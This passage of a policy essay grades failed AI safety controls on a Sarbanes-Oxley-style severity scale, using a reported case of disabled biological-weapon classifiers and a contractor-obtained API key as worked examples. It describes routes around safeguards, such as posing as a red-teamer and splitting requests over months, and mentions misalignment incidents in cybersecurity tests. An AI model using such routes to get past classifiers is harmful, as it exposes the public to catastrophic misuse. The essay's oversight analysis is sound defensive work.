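The classifiers guard against mass deaths, so the harm is catastrophic unless sound evidence rules it out. Under the rule for unknown capabilities, the assessor assumes this higher level even though Anthropic first introduced the classifiers as a precaution, when it couldn't tell whether its model was dangerous enough to need them. The assessor therefore counts the remaining safeguards.

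| Possible safeguard | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| The model's training to refuse dangerous requests | Doubtful. It was presumably running, but the classifiers exist because people find ways around it |
| Screening by the vendors | No. Many vendors couldn't have stopped a determined applicant |
| Logging and later review of flagged conversations | No. The same flag disabled it |
| The search through old transcripts in 2026 | No. It came after the conversations |

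If the refusal training counts as a safeguard, it was the only one left, and the failure starts as a significant deficiency. Otherwise, no safeguard remained and the failure is a material weakness. An assessor could settle this by testing how often skilled people got dangerous answers from the same models with the classifiers off. The assessor should also ask whether any contractors had versions trained to refuse less, since vendors' red-teamers, who are hired to make a model misbehave, might need them.

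#### Anthropic's reasons for thinking harm unlikely

Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because of what its search found. It had a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything the contractors had written during the period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

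The search results are reassuring, but the grade depends on what could have happened. The search also has a gap. According to The Next Web, a footnote in the August report concedes that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. That role would have given the attacker a ready excuse for asking about pathogens, and the transcripts would have been in the set from which staff read only 30. If those 30 came from the 378 that the model had flagged, finding nothing in them is compatible, at 95% confidence, with as many as about 34 concerning transcripts among the 378. Reading the other 348 would have taken little work compared with the search itself.

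Anthropic's second reason, as summarised in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), is that useful help with a biological weapon takes repeated interaction over weeks, and most of the contractors' conversations were short. This bears directly on the grade because, if it is right, few of the 50,000 people could have caused a catastrophe even if they had wanted to.

Short conversations don't rule out long projects, though. The contractors averaged about 2,700 exchanges each, so someone could have asked for help in small pieces over many months. The blogger thezvi also doubts the premise. An attacker stuck on one step might need only one good answer, so a single conversation could matter a great deal. The premise is probably right for a novice who needs help with everything, and weaker for a trained biologist with one gap in their knowledge.

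The time it took to notice the problem also counts against Anthropic here, because eleven months is long enough for an entire weapons project.

The scale doesn't rely on a numerical estimate of the risk because the result would depend on a guess. Suppose, as before, that one user in a million would manage to cause a disaster. With 50,000 users acting independently, the chance of at least one disaster is about 5%. If the rate is one in ten million, the chance is 0.5%. The first figure is well above the 1% threshold that applies even to merely serious harm, the second is below it, and nobody could say which rate is closer to the truth. Contractors have signed contracts under their own names, which should deter misuse, but an attacker could have sought the job for the access it gave.

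#### The grade

This evidence best supports a grade of material weakness. A grader who fully accepts Anthropic's second reason and also counts the refusal training could argue for a significant deficiency, but would have to account for another failure on the same platforms. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had used a flaw to get an API key, a credential for sending requests directly to its models. For about two weeks, the key had given access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it.

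The two failures affected the same group of people and exposed the same danger, so the assessor should consider them together. Since both ended in April, the assessor should also ask whether the outside tip led Anthropic to the larger gap. If it did, the company's own controls might never have detected that gap, and another indicator would apply.

The note on reversibility would read "partly", because Anthropic could turn the filters back on at any time but couldn't take back anything a contractor had copied down.

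### Was the new February verdict a restatement?

One change already in the public record may count as an indicator of a material weakness. In February 2026, while the filters were off, Anthropic rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "Very low but not negligible". In August, Anthropic's second risk report changed the rating for February to "low". The company explained that the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", as quoted by The Next Web.

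This looks a lot like a company restating its accounts, but not every revised figure is a restatement, because US accounting rules distinguish an *error* from a *change in estimate*. A company makes an error when it overlooks or misuses facts that existed when it prepared the accounts, and it must correct the old figures if the error is material. When new information arrives later, the company changes its estimate only from then on. For example, forgetting to count a warehouse is an error, but losing the warehouse to a later fire is not.

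The filters had been off for about nine months when Anthropic published its February rating. Anthropic could have discovered this at the time, so it made an error in the accounting sense. In the August report, Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", largely because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. But that is a change in estimate, which doesn't suggest a mistake in February.

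A restatement indicates a material weakness only if the error was material, and the parallel with accounting is less exact here. Accountants can say that profits were $30 million too high, but Anthropic's correction moved a rating from one adjective to the next, and, as thezvi points out, the adjectives don't appear to have strict definitions. The February report's summary also said that risks were "low" for each of the main threats, and concluded on that basis that Anthropic's work passed a cost-benefit test. The report would presumably have reached the same conclusion if the specific rating for these weapons had been "low".

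That argument is reasonable, but readers cared about more than the rating. A reader in February would also have relied on the description of the safeguards, and would surely have wanted to know that 50,000 people were using the models without one of the main safeguards. That makes the error material under the legal "total mix" test, even though the verdict changed by only one step. The indicator therefore applies, and even a grader who started from a significant deficiency would have to presume a material weakness.

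The parallel fails in one important respect, because an outside auditor normally examines a company's restated accounts, while the corrected rating for February is still Anthropic's own estimate. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review of the risk reports, but according to The Next Web it hasn't done so. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined part of the August report, but it didn't cover biological weapons and was based only on Anthropic's own report.

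Treating a correction as an indicator could also punish companies for honesty. Anthropic didn't have to revise an old rating, and a company that expected a worse grade might leave its mistakes uncorrected. But the correction doesn't create the weakness, which existed from the day the filters failed to run. An assessor could therefore apply the same indicator to a company that knew of an error and left its published conclusion unchanged, and treat the silence as a further sign of ineffective oversight.

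Beyond the change in the rating, Anthropic wrote that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Unknown issues can't be graded, but the missing check on whether the filters were running is a known deficiency. It affects every route by which people reach the models, including vendors' platforms, business customers and internal tools, so restoring the filters on one platform doesn't repair it. The material weakness should stay open until Anthropic has listed all of those routes, sent a test request through each one and seen the classifier block it.

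## Who assigns the grade, and how grades go wrong

The assessor in these trial gradings had nothing to lose from a severe grade. Inside a company, the people who know most about a failed control often have a launch date, a bonus or a reputation that depends on the grade. Two decades of Sarbanes-Oxley reports give some indication of how such interests affect grading.

### How often companies warned investors

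Researchers usually check the grades by working backwards from accounts that turned out to be wrong. If a company restates its accounts because of a weak control, that control was already weak when the company published the original figures, so researchers can look up what the company reported about its controls at the time.

Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that had restated their accounts and whose errors the researchers could link to control weaknesses. They found that only 32.4% had reported a material weakness while their accounts were wrong, and that the share fell over time. The others had reported that their controls were effective.

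Companies were less likely to report a weakness if they needed outside capital, were large, used one of the largest audit firms, or paid their auditor more for non-audit work. They were more likely to report one if they were in poor financial health or had recently changed managers or auditors. This fits the idea that incentives affect grades, since a new manager can blame a weakness on the last one. It isn't proof, because a large company's controls may also be harder to judge. *Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls* found a similar pattern in comparing 56 companies that had to amend their first control reports with 344 that had reported weaknesses at once. Large companies, clients of the biggest audit firms and companies with a high share of non-audit fees were more likely to need an amendment.

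Rice and Weber later joined Biyu Wu in studying 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and 2010. According to *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, the American Accounting Association's press release about the study, 134 had reported a material weakness beforehand. Of the 525 that had not, 314 acknowledged one when they restated.

The pattern has continued. GAO cites a 2023 study in which 34% of companies with unreliable accounts had received an adverse opinion on their controls in time. The other 66% had a favourable opinion that changed only after the problem became public. GAO also reviewed 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023, and managers cited ineffective controls in 93 of them.

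*Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* (Cunningham, 2025) adds figures from the Center for Audit Quality, an industry group. It is testimony to a House subcommittee by the director of a corporate governance centre. The figures count only reports that named the accounting issue that later caused the restatement.

| Source | What the researchers examined | Share with a warning beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Rice and Weber | Restating companies with known control weaknesses | 32.4% |
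| American Accounting Association | 659 restating companies, 2004 to 2010 | 20% |
| GAO, citing a 2023 study | Companies that later restated their accounts | 34% |
| Cunningham, citing the Center for Audit Quality | Control reports before material restatements, 2013 to 2022 | 8% to 26% |

All of these samples start from companies whose accounts went wrong. They leave out companies that reported a weakness, fixed it and never had to restate anything, so they probably make the grading look worse than it is. Some of the 314 companies may also have honestly missed a weakness that became obvious once they knew about the error. Even so, a reader who relied on a clean grade in these reports would have missed most of the accounting problems that later emerged.

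### Why the grade follows the error

A PCAOB board member discussed the problem in a 2015 speech, *Current Issues, Trends, and Open Questions In Audits of Internal Control*. In 2014, about 438 of the 3,874 companies with an auditor's opinion on their controls restated earlier accounts. More than 76% of the companies that restated received a clean opinion on their controls for the year they announced the restatement.

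Some of them may have fixed the weakness before the year-end date on which the grade depends. But according to the speech, SEC staff were also surprised by how rarely managers seemed to identify a material weakness unless there had been a material misstatement. The board member had heard that auditors struggle to persuade a client that a material weakness exists when nothing has gone wrong yet.

A grader can call a weakness material before it causes a misstatement. But until it does, a manager who wants a lower grade can say that the chance of a misstatement is remote, and nobody can prove otherwise.

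The manager also tends to assign the first grade. In a 2011 paper, *Detection and Severity Classifications of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Internal Control Deficiencies*, Jean Bedard and Lynford Graham studied audit firms' records from the early years of the Act. They found that auditors detected about three quarters of the deficiencies that companies had not yet repaired, mostly by testing controls, and that companies often graded deficiencies as less severe than their auditors did.

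A company that proposes its own grade has to weigh two costs. Let *C* be the immediate cost of reporting a weakness, such as a lower share price. Let *q* be the chance that a serious failure later comes to light, and *L* what the company then loses, with the subscript *r* for a company that reported the weakness and *s* for one that stayed silent. Reporting is the cheaper choice only if

$$C + q_r L_r < q_s L_s$$

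Reporting should lead to repairs, so $q_r$ is normally lower than $q_s$, but $L_r$ can be higher than $L_s$. Among the 659 restating companies, those that had given a warning were about 6% more likely to face SEC action, 5% to 10% more likely to face a class action, and 15% to 26% more likely to replace a top manager. The researchers controlled for the size and length of the misstatement and for the stock market's reaction. Their explanation is that managers who have disclosed a weakness can't plausibly claim later that they didn't know about it.

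Suppose reporting costs a company $2 million immediately, and a later failure costs it $60 million if it reported and $50 million if it did not. If reporting leads to repairs that cut the chance of failure from 10% to 2%, reporting costs $3.2 million on average and staying silent costs $5 million, so reporting is cheaper. If the repairs instead cut the chance from 1% to 0.2%, reporting costs about $2.1 million on average and staying silent costs $0.5 million.

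A company therefore gains most from staying silent when failures are rare, which is worrying for controls meant to prevent rare catastrophes. The larger potential harm doesn't fully offset this incentive, because a company can't lose more than it owns. A disaster that costs the public $500 billion may cost the developer no more than the company is worth.

### The company that graded too low

In March 2016, the SEC settled charges against Magnum Hunter Resources, a Texas oil company, and four people over how they had graded a weakness. According to the SEC (2016) order, the company's revenue grew from $6 million in 2009 to more than $100 million in 2011, largely through acquisitions. Its accounting staff couldn't keep up, and from November 2011 the company failed to complete its usual monthly closing of the books.

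Joseph Allred, a consultant who tested Magnum Hunter's controls, led the team that reported in February 2012 that the potential for error presented "substantial risk". In the same report, the team graded the understaffing as a significant deficiency without explaining why. Wayne Gray, the partner in charge of the outside audit, told the audit committee that "there is not adequate internal control over financial reporting", but chose the same grade. The finance chief and the chief accounting officer accepted that grade. Companies don't have to publish significant deficiencies, so Magnum Hunter told investors that its controls were effective.

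The two managers and Gray all relied partly on nobody having found a material error. The SEC rejected that reasoning because the test is whether such an error is reasonably possible. Gray also gave the company credit for hiring more accountants, but had not adequately considered what misstatements the staff shortage could cause or how many transactions it could affect. The chief accounting officer had signed off on a quarterly report five days after the company filed it, and no compensating control made up for the late review.

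Magnum Hunter agreed to pay $250,000, subject to approval by a bankruptcy court, according to the SEC (2016) press release. The finance chief agreed to pay $25,000 and Allred $15,000. The chief accounting officer and Gray accepted suspensions from practising before the SEC and could apply for reinstatement after a year. None admitted or denied the findings. A penalty of about 0.25% of a year's revenue, four years after the event, doesn't change the financial calculation for a company deciding whether to stay silent.

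In this case, both Allred's and Gray's descriptions of the problem were more alarming than their grades, which suggests a simple check. An AI developer could ask a second assessor to grade a failed control from its written description, without seeing the proposed grade. If the second assessor reads "substantial risk" and grades the failure a material weakness, but the first graded it a significant deficiency, the first should have to explain the difference in writing.

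### Good controls and accurate accounts

Cunningham's main criticism is of the Act's emphasis on controls, which is a deeper problem than bad grading. Good controls are neither necessary nor sufficient for accurate accounts, but in Cunningham's view the Act gave the audit of controls nearly the same status as the audit of the accounts. Companies then designed controls that were easy to audit, and auditors spent time on documentation that they could have spent on difficult accounting judgments.

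Cunningham cites an early study of 733 companies that reported material weaknesses up to 2006. Only 59% fixed the problem within a year, and 30% were still reporting the same weakness three years later. A public grade evidently doesn't guarantee that a company will fix the problem. In a recent survey, companies spent an average of about $1.6 million and 11,800 hours a year on compliance.

The argument from restatements is weaker. Cunningham points out that they surged after the Act, and that 479 companies restated their accounts in 2024, 10% more than the year before. But restatements would also surge if better controls exposed old errors. Restatements have fallen by almost three quarters from their 2006 peak of 1,788, while the number of public companies has fallen by about two fifths since the Act.

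There is also evidence that the grades are informative. The American Accounting Association's *Much criticized though it has been, this financial rule provides early warning* (2017) describes research on about 14,000 opinions on controls. Auditors had reported material weaknesses before 36 of the 127 frauds in the sample (28%), and GAO notes that such reports predicted the discovery of fraud within three years. By Cunningham's count, adverse opinions peaked at 480 in 2005. If auditors issued about 4,000 opinions that year, as they did in 2010, 12% of them were adverse. Warnings were therefore probably at least twice as common before a fraud as among companies in general, although most of the frauds had no such warning.

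Cunningham wants regulators to put the accuracy of the accounts first. For AI, the equivalent would be to worry less about whether the safety committee kept good minutes and more about whether the model is dangerous. That advice is sound up to a point, since a developer with perfect paperwork could still release a dangerous model. But an auditor can check a company's figures against invoices, bank statements and stock in a warehouse. Nobody can check a model's safety in the same way, because the tests that would reveal a danger are among the controls that might fail. Judgments about a model's safety therefore depend more heavily on the developer's controls, and errors in grading those controls matter more.

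### Four possible graders

A developer's *safety team* would usually know first that a control had failed, and would understand the consequences best. But it would often be grading its own work, or that of colleagues whose launch a severe grade would delay. Bedard and Graham's results suggest that its grades would tend to be low. It should write up the facts and let someone else decide the grade.

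*Internal audit* is more independent because it didn't build the control, but its weakness is a lack of expertise. An auditor who can't tell a serious gap in a capability test from a trivial one will have to ask the people who ran the test, and may end up adopting their grade.

A *board committee or trust* has the authority to stop a release, but it depends on others for information. OpenAI's directors, for example, learned by accident about the test of GPT-4 in India. A committee or trust also meets too rarely to grade every finding. Its best role is probably to hear appeals. It could raise a grade freely, but would have to give written reasons for lowering one.

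An *outside auditor* has the least interest in the launch date. Audit Analytics' *Restatements by SOX 404 Issuers* (2009) found that among companies that had claimed effective controls, restatement rates were 46% higher where only management had reported on the controls than where an auditor had too. The companies without an auditor's report were smaller, which may explain part of the gap. Outside auditors also want to keep their clients, and auditors reported no weakness at two thirds of the companies in Rice and Weber's sample.

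Auditors seem to do better when someone checks their work. The PCAOB reported deficiencies in 16% of the control audits it inspected at the four largest firms in 2010, and in 36% in 2013. Some auditors withdrew clean opinions and issued adverse ones during or after an inspection. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* found that auditors evaluated controls more rigorously after critical inspections.

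For AI, it might work to have internal audit assign each grade and an outside auditor grade a sample again without seeing the original grades. If the company's graders had no bias, the outsider should give the higher grade in about half of the disagreements. The chance of the outsider giving the higher grade in at least nine out of ten disagreements would be only 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. A board that saw such a result would have good reason to think the company's grades were too low, even if it couldn't tell which ones were wrong.

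### Grades in the 2026 proposals

Several proposals from 2026 would bring outside auditors into AI companies, and they come surprisingly close to a severity scale without including one.

Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels*, which rate how much confidence people can have in an audit's conclusions. The levels range from level 1, where the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, to level 4, where the auditor can rule out materially significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet.

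These levels are separate from the severity grades, so an audit at any level could find a material weakness or only a minor problem, such as a late form. The two scales would work well together, because a clean result means little if the auditor saw only what the company chose to show. A board could give a finding of "no material weakness" much less weight at assurance level 1 than at level 3.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to hire a licensed *independent verification organisation*. This verifier would report at least every six months. The government and the developer would receive each report at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate the wording after seeing the final version. Each report would have to list any deficiency or material weakness, though the bill defines neither term.

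Under another clause of the bill, a verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix. That gives verifiers a reason to report bad news, which financial auditors often lack, but also a reason to list every problem they can think of. Without defined grades, a developer could receive 60 findings and no indication of which three to fix first. The bill tells the Commerce Department to set minimum requirements for assessments within 180 days of enactment, and the department could define the grades in those requirements.

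AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers, under this bill and under similar state proposals. (Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers, while a California bill failed.) A verifier that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Rice and Weber's finding supports this objection, since companies that paid their auditors more for non-audit work were less likely to report their weaknesses. The threat of losing a licence discourages leniency, but a strict verifier would lose a client soon, while a lenient one would lose its licence only if something went wrong.

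The essay's alternative is compulsory liability insurance, which would make insurers risk their own money on their assessments. An insurer would want to know how serious a failed control was. But it would have little loss data for setting a price, and it too can go bankrupt, so it might care much less about a $500 billion disaster than about a $1 billion one. Insurance looks more promising for serious but limited harm than for catastrophes.

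A regulator could reduce the conflict without replacing the system, for instance by assigning verifiers to developers or ordering a second opinion. The FRONTIER Act would let the government require an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a body like the PCAOB to oversee auditors.

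The preprint *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026) copies more of the Act. It proposes independent audits, an oversight body and internal controls, and would have executives personally certify their companies' claims. Its abstract doesn't mention grades of deficiency, but personal certification could still help with grading, because an executive who must attest that no material weakness exists has a reason to ask how the company reached that conclusion. Cunningham, who is otherwise sceptical of the audits, also thinks executives' certifications deserve more weight.

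### The penalty for candour

Public grades could penalize the developers that look hardest for their own failures. The details of Anthropic's leaks and missing filters are public because the company disclosed them. A developer that published nothing would have no material weaknesses on its public record, and a customer comparing the two might choose the less careful company.

Supporters of mandatory reporting reasonably reply that if every developer must report using the same definition, disclosing a failure no longer marks a company as unusually careless, and a company can no longer appear safe by staying silent. A common definition also prevents one company from calling a failure a "material weakness" while a competitor describes the same failure in milder terms.

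This answer is incomplete. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, reporting was already mandatory for the 659 companies that Rice, Weber and Wu studied, and the same definition applied to all of them. Yet companies that had reported a weakness fared no better after a restatement than those that hadn't, and often fared worse. The researchers found no sign that regulators punished companies for failing to report a weakness, even in cases where the misstatement seemed intentional.

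Their study compares companies only after a restatement, so it leaves out the candid companies that presumably repaired their controls and avoided one. Avoiding a restatement is the main reward for candour. But a manager choosing a grade may think much less about a restatement that never happens than about a lawsuit that quotes the company's own report.

A reporting rule for AI would therefore have to leave a company worse off for hiding a weakness than for admitting it. Regulators could reduce the penalty for a failure that the company found, graded honestly and reported by a deadline, and increase it for one that an inspector or a journalist found first. They would also have to inspect companies that report nothing, to catch any that are hiding failures. In the American Accounting Association release, the researchers warn that enforcement will be difficult because the grades involve so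 much judgment. Written reasons for each grade would help, as they would have at Magnum Hunter, because a regulator can more easily show that a company never did the analysis than that it reached the wrong answer.

Publicly disclosing a flaw in an AI safety control can also help attackers exploit it, a problem that accounting mostly doesn't have. If a developer announces that its biological filters fail in a particular language, attackers learn which language to use. The public report could immediately give the grade, the type of danger and the date of discovery, but leave out the details until the repair is complete. The regulator and the outside auditor should get everything immediately.

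### From the grade to the repair

A grade is useful only if it has consequences. On the trial scale, the grade already determines who must be told. It could also determine whether releases may continue and who decides that the problem is over.

| Grade | Effect on releases | Who closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | None, but a named person must repair it by a set date | Internal audit |
| Significant deficiency | The board decides in writing whether the next release may go ahead | Internal audit, after testing the repair |
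| Material weakness | No release that relies on the failed control, unless a tested substitute is in place | An outside auditor, after testing the repair |

When a model is already in use, the company should respond to a material weakness by restricting access to whatever the failed control was protecting. For example, if the biological filter is off, the company could block biology entirely until the filter works again.

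The FRONTIER Act's deadlines would suit the escalation. A developer would have 14 days after an assessment to describe its corrective actions, and the verifier would have seven more to judge whether they were adequate. If the verifier found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's use.

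A hold on releases increases the pressure to choose a low grade, because a high one would block the launch. It could also encourage a company to delay grading until after the launch. The company can remove the reward for delay by starting the hold when someone discovers that a control against catastrophic harm has failed, and lifting it only when the grade is final and allows the release. This gives the company a reason to grade promptly, but the pressure for a low grade remains, which is another reason to keep the decision away from anyone responsible for the launch.

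For the last step, accountants have a ready model in the PCAOB's *AS 6115*, the standard for auditors who report on whether a material weakness still exists. Companies don't have to request such a report, since the next annual audit will cover the weakness anyway. If they do, the procedure is strict:

1. Management states a *control objective*, a specific aim that would end the weakness if the company achieved it. The auditor has to agree that it would.
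2. Management identifies every control needed to meet that objective, including old controls that it still relies on.
3. Management asserts in writing that these controls work as of a certain date, and supplies evidence. If the evidence is insufficient, the auditor can't complete the engagement.
4. The auditor tests both the design of the controls and their operation, over a long enough period to judge them.

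The developer that skipped its weapons test would fail at the first step if it answered, "we have reminded staff to run the test." A suitable objective would be that no model reaches any user until the company has completed and reviewed every required test. To meet it, the company might need a block in the release software and a reliable record of test results. The auditor would have to test both.

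How long it takes to confirm that a weakness has been fixed depends on how often the control operates. Under AS 6115, an auditor can test a daily control on almost any date, but can usually test a control over the year-end accounts only at the end of a period. A filter that screens millions of requests a day is like the daily control, and a few weeks of tests might be enough. A release committee is more like the year-end control, because no one can see whether it works until it has made a decision.

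That creates a deadlock if the material weakness is in the committee. The company can't release a model until the committee has shown that it works, and the committee can't show this without a release to review. To break the deadlock, the auditor could test the committee with the disguised cases suggested earlier, then watch it review one real model that stays on hold until the auditor is satisfied.

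The PCAOB advises against this procedure when a weakness affects so many controls that management and the auditor can't identify all the objectives involved, and suggests a full audit instead. If a developer's board had ignored warnings for a year, one successful test of one control wouldn't show that the board had started to listen. That weakness should stay open until an auditor has re-examined the whole release process.
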